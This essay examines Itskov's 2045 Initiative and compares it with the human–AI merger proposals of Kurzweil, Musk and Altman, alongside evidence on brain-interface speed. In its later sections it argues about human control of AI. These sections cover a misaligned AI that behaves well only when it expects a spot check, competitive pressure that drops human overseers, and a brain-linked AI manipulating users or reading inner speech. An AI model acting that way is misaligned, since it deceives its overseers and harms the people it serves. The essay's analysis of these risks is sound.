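# Dmitry Itskov's 2045 Initiative and merging with machines as an answer to superintelligence risk

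## What Itskov proposed and which dangers he had in mind

Dmitry Itskov (born 1980) is a Russian internet entrepreneur who founded the 2045 Initiative in February 2011. The non-profit aims to move human minds from biological bodies into artificial ones by 2045. Itskov studied at the Russian Academy of Economics and made his money with New Media Stars, a company that published online newspapers and ran an internet television channel. Journalists have called him both a multimillionaire and a billionaire, and according to Digital Trends' *How one Russian millionaire wants to save the world … with immortal cyborgs*, he refused to give a figure for his wealth when he met reporters in New York in March 2013.

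The inventor Ray Kurzweil, the entrepreneur Elon Musk and others have argued for similar technology on different grounds. They hold that humans should merge with machines so that artificial intelligence does not overtake or endanger them. Kurzweil spoke at Itskov's congress, but there is little evidence that the two men had the same reasons.

A superintelligence is an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in nearly every field. The alignment problem is the problem of making an AI system pursue what people intend and value, even when it is more capable than they are. This is difficult mainly because people can correct a weaker system when it does something they did not want, but a more capable one may be able to hide the fault or resist the correction.

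A brain–computer interface is a device that reads signals from the brain, sends signals to it, or both. With electrodes in the brain, a paralysed patient can move a cursor by intending to move a hand. A computer learns which patterns of brain activity go with which intended movements and moves the cursor to match. Mind uploading, or whole brain emulation, means copying a particular brain's structure and working into a computer so that the running program, called an upload, thinks and acts as that person would. This would require scanning the brain in very fine detail, turning the scan into a model of how each part behaves, and running the model on a powerful enough machine.

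"Merging" can mean linking a living brain to AI or moving the mind into a machine, and the two raise different problems. Both are narrower than human enhancement, which covers any biological or technical means of raising the abilities of living people. Itskov planned a brain interface first and an upload later, but the interface would connect a person to a robot body, not to an AI.

### The four avatars

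The Initiative's main effort was the Avatar Project, a four-stage plan. An avatar here is an artificial body that a person controls remotely or lives inside.

Avatar A, due by 2020, was to be a humanlike robot that users would control by thought and through which they could see, hear and feel. In a 2012 interview, Itskov said he had in mind people like the physicist Stephen Hawking, who could no longer control his body. In its video timeline, which the podcaster Nikola Danaylov reproduced (Danaylov (2012), in *2045*), the Initiative expected the avatar to become "as popular as a car" between 2015 and 2020.

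In Avatar B, due by 2025, surgeons would remove the brain from a dying body and connect it to a life-support system in an android. UPI (2013) reported that they would transfer some of the spinal cord too. Itskov reasoned that most people die because other organs fail, and that the brain could last 200 to 300 years if something else kept it supplied. He gave no source for that figure, and dementia becomes more common with age, which counts against it.

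Avatar C, due by 2035, is the mind-uploading stage, in which a person's personality is transferred to an artificial brain at the end of life. The 2012 timeline scheduled a "colossal" effort to reverse-engineer the brain for the preceding five years. Itskov pictured the patient going under anaesthetic and waking up in the new body.

Avatar D, due by 2045, would have no solid body. The mind would run on a computer and appear as something like a hologram, perhaps after an earlier stage with bodies made of tiny robots that change shape on command. People would travel by sending their minds to a body somewhere else. Itskov called Avatar D a dream.

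### What came of it

The target dates for Avatars A and B have passed, and neither has been achieved. Some of the technology for Avatar A already existed when Itskov was promoting it, as laboratory monkeys were moving robotic arms by thought. Vice pointed out that the machines shown at his 2013 congress were further from the goal than they looked. The Japanese roboticist Hiroshi Ishiguro brought an android double of himself that he operated by remote control, with no link to his brain. Nigel Ackland controlled his bionic arm with the muscles of his upper arm and had no feeling in its fingers. No surgeon has moved a human brain into a machine, as Avatar B would require.

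The 2035 date also looks out of reach, though it is still nine years away. Daily Maverick's *Mind uploading* (2025) reported that scientists had mapped the whole brain of a fly and tiny portions of a mouse's, but lacked both the computing power and the knowledge to simulate a human one.

Itskov spent about $3 million, but reports differ on what the money covered. MIT Technology Review (2013) reported it as the cost of the New York congress, including speakers' fees, while Vice reported it as the total he had put into the Initiative, all from his own money. These are probably the same $3 million. Either way, it was far less than the several hundred million he hoped to raise, or the $100 million with which the US government had just launched its own brain-mapping programme.

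His most visible purchase was an android copy of his own head, which he ordered from the roboticist David Hanson as the highlight of the congress. MIT Technology Review and Vice reported that the head arrived late, that Itskov was apparently unhappy with its realism, and that it stayed backstage. UPI reported that he unveiled it, but the other account is better supported. Itskov wrote afterwards that failure is "a part of the road to success."

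Itskov wrote to all 1,226 people on the Forbes list of billionaires in 2012, seeking larger sums. None publicly gave anything, although he told Rubleva (2013), for her profile *I, Robot*, that there had been some private interest. His talks with Russian officials were "inconclusive." In March 2013 he admitted to reporters that it had been "naive thinking" to expect everyone to be interested once he had raised the question. He now planned a company. *How would you like to invest in immortality?* (Dillow, 2013) described it as a research centre that would reinvest all its profits in research for ten years and let its early investors have the first artificial bodies.

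That same month, Itskov and 21 others asked UN Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon in an open letter to support the Avatar Project and a "new evolutionary strategy" for humanity. Global Future 2045's *22 Leading Scientists, Technologists, Entrepreneurs and Spiritual Leaders Issue Open Letter* (2013) lists the signatories, including Kurzweil. Global Future 2045 was the name of the Initiative's congresses. The first drew 1,500 participants in Moscow in February 2012, and the second met at Lincoln Center in New York in June 2013.

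Itskov remained confident for some years. "I'm 100 per cent confident it will happen," he told the BBC. Bolton (2016) quoted the remark in *Russian billionaire Dmitry Itskov seeks 'immortality' by uploading his brain*, shortly before the BBC was due to air *The Immortalist*, its film about him. In 2017 Itskov published a paper in a Russian university journal. Public information becomes sparse after that, and there is no visible sign of activity by the Initiative in 2025 or 2026.

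### Doubts about the roadmap

Some of the sharpest doubts came from people Itskov had invited. George Church, a Harvard geneticist on the speaker list for New York, said in The New York Times in June 2013 that the plan had "a lot of dots that aren't connected" and was "not a real road map." Lazar Puhalo, a retired Orthodox archbishop who had signed the letter to Ban, told the congress that "a lot of this stuff can't be done," according to The Moscow Times' *Tycoon Wants to Move Mind to Machine* (2013).

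Church's complaint seems right, and the worst gap is between the second and third stages. To build Avatar A, engineers must decode intended movements and feed sensations back. Avatar B requires doctors to keep a brain alive. No one would learn from either task which features of a brain a computer must reproduce for the result to be the same person, and Avatar C depends on knowing that.

Itskov answered by comparing his project with the American space programme, whose success would have seemed impossible thirty years before the moon landing. Martine Rothblatt, founder of the biotechnology company United Therapeutics, likewise called the plan no wilder than liver and kidney transplants were in the early 1960s. These comparisons are a fair reason not to call things impossible, but they don't supply the missing steps. Physicists in 1939 lacked the engineering and the money for a flight to the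 moon but already understood its mechanics, whereas nobody has a comparable theory of what a copied mind must preserve.

Miguel Nicolelis, a pioneer of brain–computer interfaces, has a more basic objection. "The brain is not computable," he says in Air & Space's *The Quest to Upload Your Mind Into the Digital Space*. He gives two reasons in The Mind of the Universe's *Miguel Nicolelis*. The first is that important parts of the mind's working are analogue, meaning that they vary continuously, and a digital process can approximate an analogue one but cannot emulate it. The second is that the brain constantly rewires itself in response to the world, so it has no separate software and hardware, and no code that could be extracted and run elsewhere.

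Neither reason is conclusive. A digital recording only approximates a sound, but listeners accept it because the error is too small to hear, so Nicolelis must also claim that no approximation of a brain could ever be close enough. The second reason would rule out extracting the brain's program, but it is a weaker objection to simulating the tissue and its rewiring, because programs that alter themselves as they run are common.

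The neuroscientist Ken Hayworth, another signatory, denies Nicolelis's premise and holds that the brain is only a computer, though the most sophisticated one on earth. The Russian philosopher David Dubrovsky, who also signed, gave the argument behind this view (Dubrovsky, in *Кибернетическое бессмертие*, or "Cybernetic Immortality"). He wrote that the same set of functions, including mental functions, can run on physically different materials. But he conceded that copying all the information in a brain onto a chip would no more create a person than writing it down in a book would. He thought the self-organising activity that makes experience belong to someone must also be reproduced, and he called this the hardest part of the problem.

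Itskov did not address such objections in his 2017 paper on the project's cultural roots (Itskov, in *Социокультурные аспекты дискуссий о кибернетическом субстрате как этапе глобального проекта бессмертия*). He attributed the criticism less to doubts about feasibility than to "inertia" in people's view of the world, which may be true of some of his critics but not of Church or Nicolelis.

### Death, crisis and a change of consciousness

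Itskov's main reason was to overcome death. "People need to have the right to live, and not to die," he said in New York, and in the 2017 paper he called overcoming death the main question, without which piecemeal improvements to human life would be slow and ineffective. In a 2012 interview he spoke of his grandparents' deaths and Hawking's illness. He also said that he didn't want to force anyone, and that people would live ordinary lives in ordinary bodies and decide near the end whether to go on in another. The AI-risk argument implies a different timing, because someone who merges to keep pace with machines can hardly wait until old age to do it.

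His second reason was the state of the world. The letter to Ban described ecological, political, "anthropological," economic and other crises, as well as wars, wasted resources, pollution, and leaders who think only about short-term stability. According to the letter, humanity had to choose between "the abyss of global degradation" and a new model of development. Itskov told Rubleva that natural selection no longer works on humans and that the species will degrade unless it acts.

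Itskov argued, roughly, that a new body would help with pollution because all present problems come from the nature of the human being, which is body and consciousness. In his account, an artificial body would need no shelter and would take food only for pleasure, so people who had one would make few demands on the planet. When the 2012 interviewer raised overpopulation, he replied that the new people could settle in space. He thought the project could be "even better than sustainable development." The argument works only if most of humanity makes the change soon, which is hard to reconcile with a choice that each person makes at the end of life.

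The third reason was spiritual. Itskov said his own turn away from business began with a "spiritual change," after which he stopped collecting $20,000 watches, and he expected humanity to change in a similar way. On the Initiative's timeline, people would find war and violence unacceptable and make spiritual self-improvement their priority by 2045–2050. Dubrovsky argued that consumerism, selfishness and aggression are destroying nature and society, and that because our biology sets our basic values, a mind free of bodily needs would have higher ones. But Itskov also promised in 2012 that people would remain the "same humans but in different bodies with same feelings," in which case a faithful copy of an aggressive man would presumably be aggressive too.

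### Artificial intelligence in Itskov's statements

The letter to Ban, as Global Future 2045 released and summarised it, does not mention artificial intelligence among the crises. The omission is a little surprising because the signatories included Kurzweil; Ben Goertzel, who was trying to build a machine with general intelligence; and Anders Sandberg of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which studied threats to human survival. The interviews cited here and the 2017 paper do not warn about dangerous AI either, though Itskov may have done so elsewhere. Dubrovsky's own list of threats to humanity includes nuclear war, genetic mutation and dangers from space, but not AI.

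When Itskov and the Initiative mentioned AI, they treated it as a help or a product. UPI reported that Itskov thought AI development was important but saw the real business opportunity in letting people "transition" to new bodies. Dillow listed AI among the fields he expected the Initiative to advance. The 2012 timeline had androids replacing factory workers and a robot servant in every home by 2020, and described both as breakthroughs.

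A few remarks come closer to a worry about technology. Itskov told The Moscow Times that he wanted to shape the future and "avoid any scenario that could damage humanity," and he discussed with Vice the possibility of someone hacking an uploaded mind. Robohub's *Global Future 2045 takes a hard look at today* described the purpose of the New York congress as raising concern about science advancing with no thought for "a loss of humanity." But that is a journalist's description of his intention, and the phrase could as easily refer to people losing their human qualities as to machines taking over.

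The best evidence of the plan's origin is a March 2012 interview in which Itskov told Danaylov that he had not at first known the concept of the singularity, the point at which machine intelligence surpasses human intelligence and change becomes too fast to foresee (Danaylov (2012), in *Dmitry Itskov*). The plan therefore probably did not begin as a way to escape superintelligence, although he could have feared AI without knowing the term. He advised people who feared the future to dream more often and to think about the benefits as well as the risks.

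## The argument that humans should merge with AI

Kurzweil, Musk and Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, have all argued that people should join themselves to artificial intelligence. None of them sets the argument out in formal steps, but it comes to four premises:

1. AI will far exceed unaided humans.
2. Humans who stay separate from AI will lose control of the future, or at least their relevance to it.
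3. Joining people to AI lets their abilities grow with it.
4. The joined mind keeps human values.

The conclusion is that merging keeps the future in human hands.

Premises 1 and 2 give a reason to merge, and premises 3 and 4 claim that merging would work. The argument needs all four. If premise 3 is false, people with implants fall behind AI anyway, and if premise 4 is false, the merged minds keep up but may no longer want what people want. The argument also assumes, without saying so, that people can merge before superintelligence arrives, since merging can't help much after that.

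All three men mainly have in mind linking a living brain to AI, and they lean on different premises.

### Kurzweil

Kurzweil has put dates on premise 1. He first predicted in 1999 that AI would reach human level by 2029, and in 2005 he put the singularity at 2045. He kept both dates in his 2024 book *The Singularity Is Nearer*, according to Sarosiek's critical review, *Ray Kurzweil's manifesto of technological utopia* (2025). Fortune (2026) cited them in July, when remarks by Altman and Musk drew new attention to the singularity. In an interview covered in TWiT's *Beyond AGI*, apparently from 2025, Kurzweil said that human-level AI must do "what an expert in every field can do, all at the same time."

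The link to AI would come in the 2030s. Kurzweil explained it in *Ray Kurzweil*, an episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast recorded before the book came out. He locates thinking in the neocortex, a part of the brain whose levels are arranged roughly like a pyramid, and he would connect the small top level to cloud computing. He regards a smartphone as a clumsy version of this link, because it already makes its owner smarter but the owner has to find it, turn it on and ask. Once the link exists, the part of the mind that runs on computers would grow as computing gets cheaper. He expects people to be about a million times more intelligent by 2045.

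He has said less about how to build the link. He told the podcast that Neuralink, Musk's brain-implant company, lacked the necessary bandwidth (the amount of information a connection carries per second). He later told TWiT that the link wouldn't require surgery or wearing anything. Sarosiek objects that connecting brains to the cloud depends on neuroscience breakthroughs that are still speculative. She seems right, and the 2030s begin in a little over three years.

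Kurzweil hardly uses premise 2. He told TWiT that "it won't be us versus AI" because people and AI will not be separate parties. He may accept a mild form of the premise, though. When asked about lost jobs, he said that merging would make everyone smarter, which suggests that people who didn't merge would struggle.

He supports premise 4 by saying that AI comes from people and is "not an alien invasion." But he also thinks people must train AI to mirror human reasoning and must improve their own ethical ideals. If so, the good values come from the training, not the link, and someone still has to solve the alignment problem.

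### Musk

Musk relies much more on the danger of superintelligence. He made his case most fully in interviews for Wait But Why's *Neuralink and the Brain's Magical Future*, a long 2017 essay. In 2015 he had told the same writer that nobody should build superintelligent AI, but by 2017 he had decided that his warnings were having no effect and that AI would surpass people "by a lot". He feared that a small group would monopolise it or that it would escape human control. He said people who didn't merge with it would end up useless or like a pet, and he called being like a house cat "a good outcome".

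Musk thinks the main obstacle is how slowly people communicate. They can take in a whole scene at a glance, but they answer by speaking or by moving two thumbs over a phone. He argued that an AI with such a slow partner would carry on by itself, and that the more separate it became, the "more likely it is to turn on us." A fast enough link would instead make the AI a third layer of the mind, alongside the limbic system, which produces urges and emotions, and the cortex, which does most of the thinking. A hungry person says "I'm hungry," not "my limbic system is hungry." Musk thinks that a person whose AI layer solved a problem would likewise feel that they had solved it themselves.

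The comparison also seems to be his main support for premise 4. The cortex is far more intelligent than the limbic system, but much of what it does serves the limbic system's drives, and an AI layer might serve the cortex in the same way.

Musk also wanted "billions of individual human-AI symbiotes" to make decisions together, so that no government or company could hold all the power. In a 2018 interview reported in Axios' *Elon Musk*, he again argued that humans must merge with machines to overcome an "existential threat." He compared people without AI to the gorillas and chimpanzees that humans have confined to small corners of the world. He thought an implant that could prevent such a fate was about a decade away.

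Musk was still making the argument about bandwidth in September 2026, when he told Chinese state television that people communicate at a peak of about 100 bits per second and computers at about a trillion, as reported in 每经网's *下一个10年押注人类带宽 马斯克布局生物增强* (2026). At those rates, a person would need more than 300 years to pass on what a computer sends in one second. Musk said that even a friendly AI would find talking to people like talking to trees, and that anything that speeds up human communication will improve alignment between people and machines.

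Musk is now less sure that people will stay in charge. Népszava's *Elon Musk* (2026) reported that he told The Economist in July that AI would exceed the combined intelligence of humanity in about five years. In the September interview, which China Youth Online published at greater length, he put the chance of a good future at 90 per cent and the risk that machines will replace people at 10 per cent. His biographer Walter Isaacson interviewed him in October. According to the Chinese version on Huxiu, a business news site, Musk said that humans could not realistically keep control of a superintelligence, which might treat them as people treat chimpanzees in a nature reserve. When Isaacson asked which principle of alignment mattered most, Musk named seeking the truth, together with curiosity about the universe.

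This gives up at least the strong form of the four-premise argument's conclusion, leaving the more modest claim that a faster link would make AI more likely to take people into account. Musk was never certain that it would do more. When the Wait But Why writer pointed out in 2017 that a computer would still think far faster than a person with an implant, Musk agreed that the plan didn't solve every problem but called it "directionally correct."

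### Altman and Merge Labs

Altman, who founded OpenAI with Musk and others, published a blog post called "The Merge" in December 2017. He accepted premise 1, that superhuman AI would come unless humanity destroyed itself first. For premise 2, he compared humans and AI to two species that will come into conflict because both want to dominate the planet. He wrote that humans could either merge with AI or be its "biological bootloader" and then fade away. A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and hands over to the main system.

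Altman offered little support for the other two premises. By a merge he meant anything from electrodes in the brain to becoming "really close friends with a chatbot," and he thought it had already begun, because phones and social media feeds were steering what people did and felt. This is a much looser idea than Musk's, and a poor example of people gaining power from AI, since Altman wrote that he had a very hard time resisting the algorithms. On values, he hoped for "one team" whose members all care about one another, but did not explain why a merge would produce it.

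By June 2025, when he published "The Gentle Singularity," Altman had come to treat linking brains to AI as something people might do once AI was safe. He proposed that the industry first solve the alignment problem and then make superintelligence cheap and widely available. He thought high-bandwidth brain interfaces might exist by about 2035 and that some people would choose to "plug in," while many would go on living much as before. In May 2026, as The Nation (2026) reported, he wrote that OpenAI wanted to build tools to "augment and elevate people" rather than entities to replace them.

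Altman is also a co-founder, in a personal capacity, of Merge Labs, a company that develops brain–computer interfaces. Its mission is "bridging biological and artificial intelligence to maximize human ability, agency, and experience," according to *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026), OpenAI's announcement of its investment in the company. The first funding round raised $252 million from OpenAI, the investment firm Bain Capital, the video game executive Gabe Newell and others, according to Core Memory's *OpenAI and Sam Altman Back A Bold New Take*. TechInformed relayed reports that the round valued Merge Labs at about $850 million.

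Merge Labs wants to reach many more neurons than existing implants do, without pushing electrodes into the brain. Electrodes detect only nearby cells and go a few millimetres deep, whereas ultrasound can pass through almost the whole brain. Ultrasound alone shows neural activity poorly, so the company would add proteins whose response to a cell's activity ultrasound can detect. Core Memory's writer presumed that a gene therapy would have to deliver the proteins, and noted that no existing one spreads widely enough through the brain. The first devices might sit just outside the brain's protective membrane. The company will begin with medical trials, and its co-founder Alex Blania expects the work to take "many years."

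OpenAI's announcement describes brain interfaces as a natural way to use AI and does not present them as protection against it. Blania told Core Memory that such a device was as important as human-level AI because it would make the technology "meaningful to us." His claim is close to premise 3 and doesn't require premise 2.

### What brain interfaces can do in late 2026

Neuralink's first human recipient was Noland Arbaugh, who was paralysed from the neck down in a 2016 accident. In January 2024 a surgeon opened his skull and a robot sewed threads carrying electrodes into his motor cortex, which controls movement. He can now move a cursor by thought, and wanted the implant partly to play video games again. In *The Merge*, a magazine profile of Arbaugh, Vance wrote that other people communicate with AI through chat windows while Arbaugh would have it "fused right into his brain." That is an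 exaggeration, because the implant only gives him a cursor, which he can use to open a chat window like anyone else.

Neuralink had 21 trial participants in January 2026 and reported no serious adverse events related to the device, according to Santhosh (2026) in *Elon Musk's Neuralink says it has 21 participants enrolled in trials*. In November it reported more than 30 participants and announced that the US Food and Drug Administration had approved a pivotal trial, the late-stage kind that can support an application to sell a device. Silverman explained in *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* that the approval allows the company to run the trial and that the implant is still experimental. People with ALS, a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling movement, may be eligible.

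Participants use the implant to control computers, phones and robotic arms. Able-bodied people control a mouse at 8 to 10 bits per second, according to Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026), and one participant passed 10 within his first week. In October Neuralink reported a record of 11.32. Its engineers had trained the decoding software on 50,000 hours of brain recordings, which also let it work for weeks without recalibration.

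Researchers outside the company have measured their results in words per minute. In a study described in Scientific American's *Brain implant allows people who are paralyzed to type using their thoughts*, an AI model matched two people's movements to keys on a keyboard. The faster of the two, who had a spinal cord injury, typed 22 words per minute and got 1.6 per cent of them wrong. An earlier implant in a speech-related area of the brain had reached 78 words per minute, roughly half the speed of ordinary conversation.

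Paradromics, a competitor, advertises more than 200 bits per second for its implant, but this figure comes from a benchmark test of the hardware, and no patient is known to have communicated at that rate.

These are large gains for people who cannot move or speak, but they don't yet support premise 3. Neuralink's record matches the speed of a good mouse user and is about a ninth of the 100 bits per second that Musk gives as the human peak. In August 2024, he suggested on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Elon Musk*) that the rate might reach a million bits per second in five years. To meet that date, the company would have to improve its record nearly 90,000-fold in under three years. Musk also said in 2017 that people without disabilities could be using the technology in eight to ten years. That period ends next year, but the new trial is for people with a serious illness.

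Sending information into the brain is further behind. Neuralink is developing an implant called Blindsight, which would stimulate the visual part of the brain in blind people, but it was still waiting for its first human participant when Neurotech Reports covered it. Kurzweil's link would have to carry facts and ideas into the brain, which is much harder than making someone see spots of light.

### How Itskov's plan differs

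| | Main aim | What is joined or replaced | Timetable | Role of AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Itskov | Overcoming death | The body, then the brain | Four stages, 2020 to 2045 | A help or a product |
| Kurzweil | Far greater intelligence | The neocortex and cloud computing | Link in the 2030s, singularity by 2045 | Part of the person |
| Musk | Not being left behind or harmed by AI | The brain and a personal AI | Healthy users by about 2027, as he saw it in 2017 | A danger, and a third layer of the mind |
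| Altman | Avoiding conflict with AI (2017), making better use of it (2025) | The brain and AI, or just people and their devices | Gradual, with fast interfaces perhaps by 2035 | A possible rival, later a tool |

Kurzweil's view is the closest to Itskov's. He too treats death as a technical problem, and Sarosiek quotes him comparing consciousness to a picture file that looks the same on any disk. Itskov's Avatar C depends on the same idea. Both men also chose 2045, but Kurzweil chose it for a leap in intelligence that he expects AI to bring about, and Itskov for the last of his artificial bodies.

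Itskov's plan does not depend on premises 1 and 2. If AI stopped improving tomorrow, people would still die, so Itskov would keep his main reason for leaving the body, but Musk would lose his reason for putting implants into healthy people. If doctors found a way to stop ageing in ordinary bodies, Itskov would lose his main reason and Musk would keep his. Itskov does need something like premise 4, because his plan is pointless unless the mind in the new body is still the same person's. But he needs it to be true of a copied brain, while Musk needs it to be true of a living brain with a much more intelligent AI attached.

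Existing technology is closer to Itskov's first stage, Avatar A, than to what Musk wants. One Neuralink participant has fed himself with a robotic arm that he controlled by thought. This is a small part of Avatar A, though the arm is not a whole body and the implant does not restore sensation.

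## Would a brain interface keep humans in control?

Linking living brains to AI would protect people only if their abilities grew along with the AI's (premise 3) and the linked mind kept human values (premise 4). Musk bases his case for premise 3 on the assumption that people think quickly but communicate slowly, so a better connection would let them keep up. Several critics reply that the brain itself is slow.

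### The speed of the brain

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in chapter 2 of *Superintelligence* (2014), two years before Musk co-founded Neuralink, that sending more data into the brain would do little to make a person think or learn faster. The retina can already transmit nearly 10 million bits per second, and the visual cortex is very good at interpreting them. More data would make a big difference only if engineers also upgraded the parts of the brain that make sense of it, which is nearly the whole brain. An implant that did all that work would amount to a human-level AI, and anyone who could build one could run it outside the body, without surgery.

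Bostrom also thought that healthy people could get most of the benefits of an implant from an ordinary computer, without risking infection, bleeding or cognitive decline. The risk looks smaller now than it did in 2014, because Neuralink has reported no serious adverse events related to its device. But the device has been tested on few people, and they have far more to gain from it than a healthy person does.

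He also doubted that people could download thoughts from one brain to another. According to *SRG 4*, a reading-group guide to the book, he reasoned that each brain represents concepts in its own way, with no standard format. Kurzweil's link between the neocortex and the cloud would presumably have to learn each user's format separately.

Bostrom was mostly discussing how information gets into the brain, whereas Musk complains about how slowly it gets out. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, estimated that human behaviour carries only about 10 bits per second. A bit here is the answer to one yes-or-no question with equally likely answers. For each task, the two neuroscientists worked out how many different results a person could have produced in the time, ignoring variations that don't matter, such as how hard a typist hits a key. An advanced typist manages 120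 words a minute, or two per second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, which gives:

2 words per second × 5 characters per word × 1 bit per character = 10 bits per second

In an interview, The Transmitter's *Explaining ‘the largest unexplained number in brain science’*, Meister rejected the idea that the typist's fingers are the problem, because people seem to take in information for a task about as slowly as they act on it. In one record-breaking attempt, a competitor inspected a Rubik's cube for 5.5 seconds and then solved it blindfolded. The cube has about 2<sup>65</sup> possible arrangements, so he took in about 65 bits, or 11.8 bits per second. A memory champion who learned 1,467 binary digits in five minutes took in about 5 bits per second.

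Zheng and Meister's table includes higher figures, such as 28 to 45 bits per second for reading and 39 for speech across 17 languages, so their figure of 10 bits per second is an order-of-magnitude estimate. They still predict that Musk would communicate through an implant at about that rate and could just as well use a telephone. They call the feeling that one's inner life runs much faster than one's speech "the Musk illusion."

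The main criticism is that the estimate counts too little of what the brain does. Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist at Case Western Reserve University, told Zimmer (2024) of The New York Times that it leaves out the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip, and that including them would make the rate vastly higher. He and a colleague, Pruszynski, later published the objection in a comment. According to the summary in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026), they hold that people control their movements largely without thinking, and that this control uses most of their neurons and accounts for most of the information they process.

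But Sauerbrei also told Zimmer that the argument was "pretty airtight" for conscious tasks, and supervising an AI is a conscious task. Matt Angle of Paradromics, whose business is high-bandwidth implants, says perception and behaviour stay below 50 bits per second across a wide range of cognitive tasks (Angle, *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*).

A more promising objection is that all these measurements come from people using ordinary bodies, which might hide a faster stream of plans and ideas. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, treats this as an open empirical question but doubts that tapping such a stream would help much. An implant can record many signals, and software can decode some of them, but the person still has to form a thought, select it and confirm that they mean it. Jiang therefore expects large early gains, especially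 for people with paralysis, and diminishing returns after that.

This seems right to me as far as the evidence goes.

Musk's plan would still fail if the estimate of 10 bits per second were five times too low. The true rate would then be 50 bits per second, which is half of what he gives as the human peak and far below the million he has hoped for. Neuralink's record of 11.32 bits per second is already close to the typical human rate, though the company measures it differently.

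Musk's defenders could reply that control doesn't take much bandwidth, since a judge can settle a case with one word. But a person can also say no through a keyboard, so by this reasoning an implant isn't needed. This kind of control also works only if the AI presents the choice honestly and carries out the decision as intended, and ensuring that it does is most of the alignment problem.

### Why competition would drop the human

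A person who can veto an AI's decisions may still be too slow to be worth keeping in the loop. In *On Controllability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2020) considers a human and an AI combined into a single cyborg. He accepts that the combination may have advantages at first, but argues that as the AI improves and the brain stays the same, the human part becomes "nothing but a bottleneck" and eventually loses its share of control, openly or in effect. He allows that genetic enhancement or uploading might overcome the brain's limits, but thinks this would replace humanity with what is essentially a different species.

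Yampolskiy had looked at such proposals before in *Responses to Catastrophic AGI Risk* (2015), where he and Kaj Sotala surveyed proposed responses to advanced AI. They treated human enhancement as one option for society, alongside regulating AI research or giving it up, and discussed whether competition would change enhanced people too.

To illustrate the bottleneck with invented numbers, suppose an AI takes 10 seconds to do a task and a person takes 1 second to check the result.

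| Case | AI's work | Human check | Total for the pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10 s | 1 s | 11 s |
| AI becomes 100 times faster | 0.1 s | 1 s | 1.1 s |
| Faster AI, and a link halves the checking time | 0.1 s | 0.5 s | 0.6 s |
| Faster AI, and the person checks one task in 100 | 0.1 s | 0.01 s on average | 0.11 s |

Suppose an AI takes 10 seconds to do a task and a person takes one second to check the result. The check adds only a tenth to the time, and a company might accept that delay to avoid mistakes. Once the AI is 100 times faster, it needs 0.1 seconds alone and 1.1 seconds with the person, which is 11 times as long. A company that drops the human then has a large advantage over one that doesn't. The pair will always need at least the one second the person takes, however fast the AI becomes.

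A brain link shortens only the part of that second spent on communication. If communication takes up half of it, the human-AI pair is still six times slower than the AI alone. Spot checks take much less time, but they leave 99 tasks in 100 unchecked, and a capable AI with bad goals might behave well whenever it expected a check.

The best reply is that governments can stop companies from removing the human. Regulators still require airlines to put two pilots in the cockpit, although the autopilot does much of the flying. *Cognition spaces* (2026) describes closely joined human–AI systems in which the human can still monitor and constrain the whole. But the paper suggests that selection will favour whatever improves the joint system's performance, and warns of dependence or lost autonomy where nothing constrains it. In that case, keeping the human in place depends on the rules, which would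 have to bind every serious competitor, including those in other countries.

Any company can run an AI without a person attached, whereas the cortex evolved with no way to work without the rest of the brain. This difference weakens another reply, suggested by Musk's comparison with the limbic system, that an AI might stay joined to a slower human as the cortex stayed joined to the slower limbic system.

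### A defence of brain add-ons

In *Assessing Human Intelligence Augmentation Strategies Using Brain Machine Interfaces and Brain Organoids*, Kitamura (2025) argues that adding technology to the brain is a scalable answer to advancing AI. He thinks add-ons have more room to grow than replacement parts, which must fit inside the skull. In his model, a person with an interface has a processing capacity of Φ<sub>H</sub> + ΔΦ′, where Φ<sub>H</sub> is the natural brain's capacity and ΔΦ′ is the machine's, which has no upper limit.

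He then adds a condition that greatly weakens the defence. For a decision to count as the user's own, the user's brain must do the processing that settles it. The brain must also handle whatever passes between it and the machine, and it can't handle more than its own capacity:

I<sub>flow</sub> ≤ Φ<sub>H</sub>

This limits what the person can really consent to, however powerful the machine becomes. Kitamura assumes that AI's ability grows exponentially, so it eventually exceeds that limit and an interface alone is no longer enough. His argument differs from Yampolskiy's but reaches the same conclusion about interfaces.

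His solution is to add brain organoids, pieces of brain tissue grown from stem cells, to increase the capacity of the biological part. He would combine them with an interface to limit the amount of tissue needed, because he assumes that more tissue poses a greater risk to the user's sense of identity.

All this rests on assumptions rather than experiments, and Kitamura acknowledges that integrating organoids and interfaces into the human brain remains a challenge for future research. He also doesn't address how fast the technology could develop, which matters a great deal if AI grows exponentially. If AI's ability doubled every year and a person's capacity rose in proportion to their brain tissue, after ten years they would need about a thousand brains' worth of tissue to keep up, which would weigh more than a tonne.

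### Whose goals the linked mind would have

Even a fast enough link would leave the AI with whatever goals its developers had given it. In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell explains that those goals may be wrong because developers usually build a machine to pursue a fixed objective and can't specify everything people care about. Greater intelligence won't fix the omission, because getting better at a task doesn't change the goal. Russell gives the example of a self-driving car, which doesn't start refusing to go to addresses divisible by 17 as it becomes a better driver.

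A brain link wouldn't fix a misaligned system, and it would give that system access to the user's brain. Russell's example of existing harm is social media algorithms that learned to get more clicks by manipulating people's preferences. A high-bandwidth implant could reveal much more than clicks do. Jiang notes that it might detect a word the user is preparing, an action they later cancel or an emotion they haven't reported. Kunz, Krasa and colleagues (2025) write in *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses* that speech implants have already prompted discussion about whether they could decode private inner speech.

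If the link also sent signals into the brain, the system could act on what it learned. Musk wants people to experience the AI layer's ideas as their own, but that would make manipulation harder to notice.

Musk's best reply is that faster communication would tell an AI more about what people want. This is plausible, and it could help if developers had already made the AI care about what people want. But a misaligned system may understand people perfectly well. Russell makes this point against the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who thinks a program clever enough to subvert society would have to understand the problems it was causing. Russell agrees that the machine may be aware of them, but says it won't treat them as problems if its objective leaves them out.

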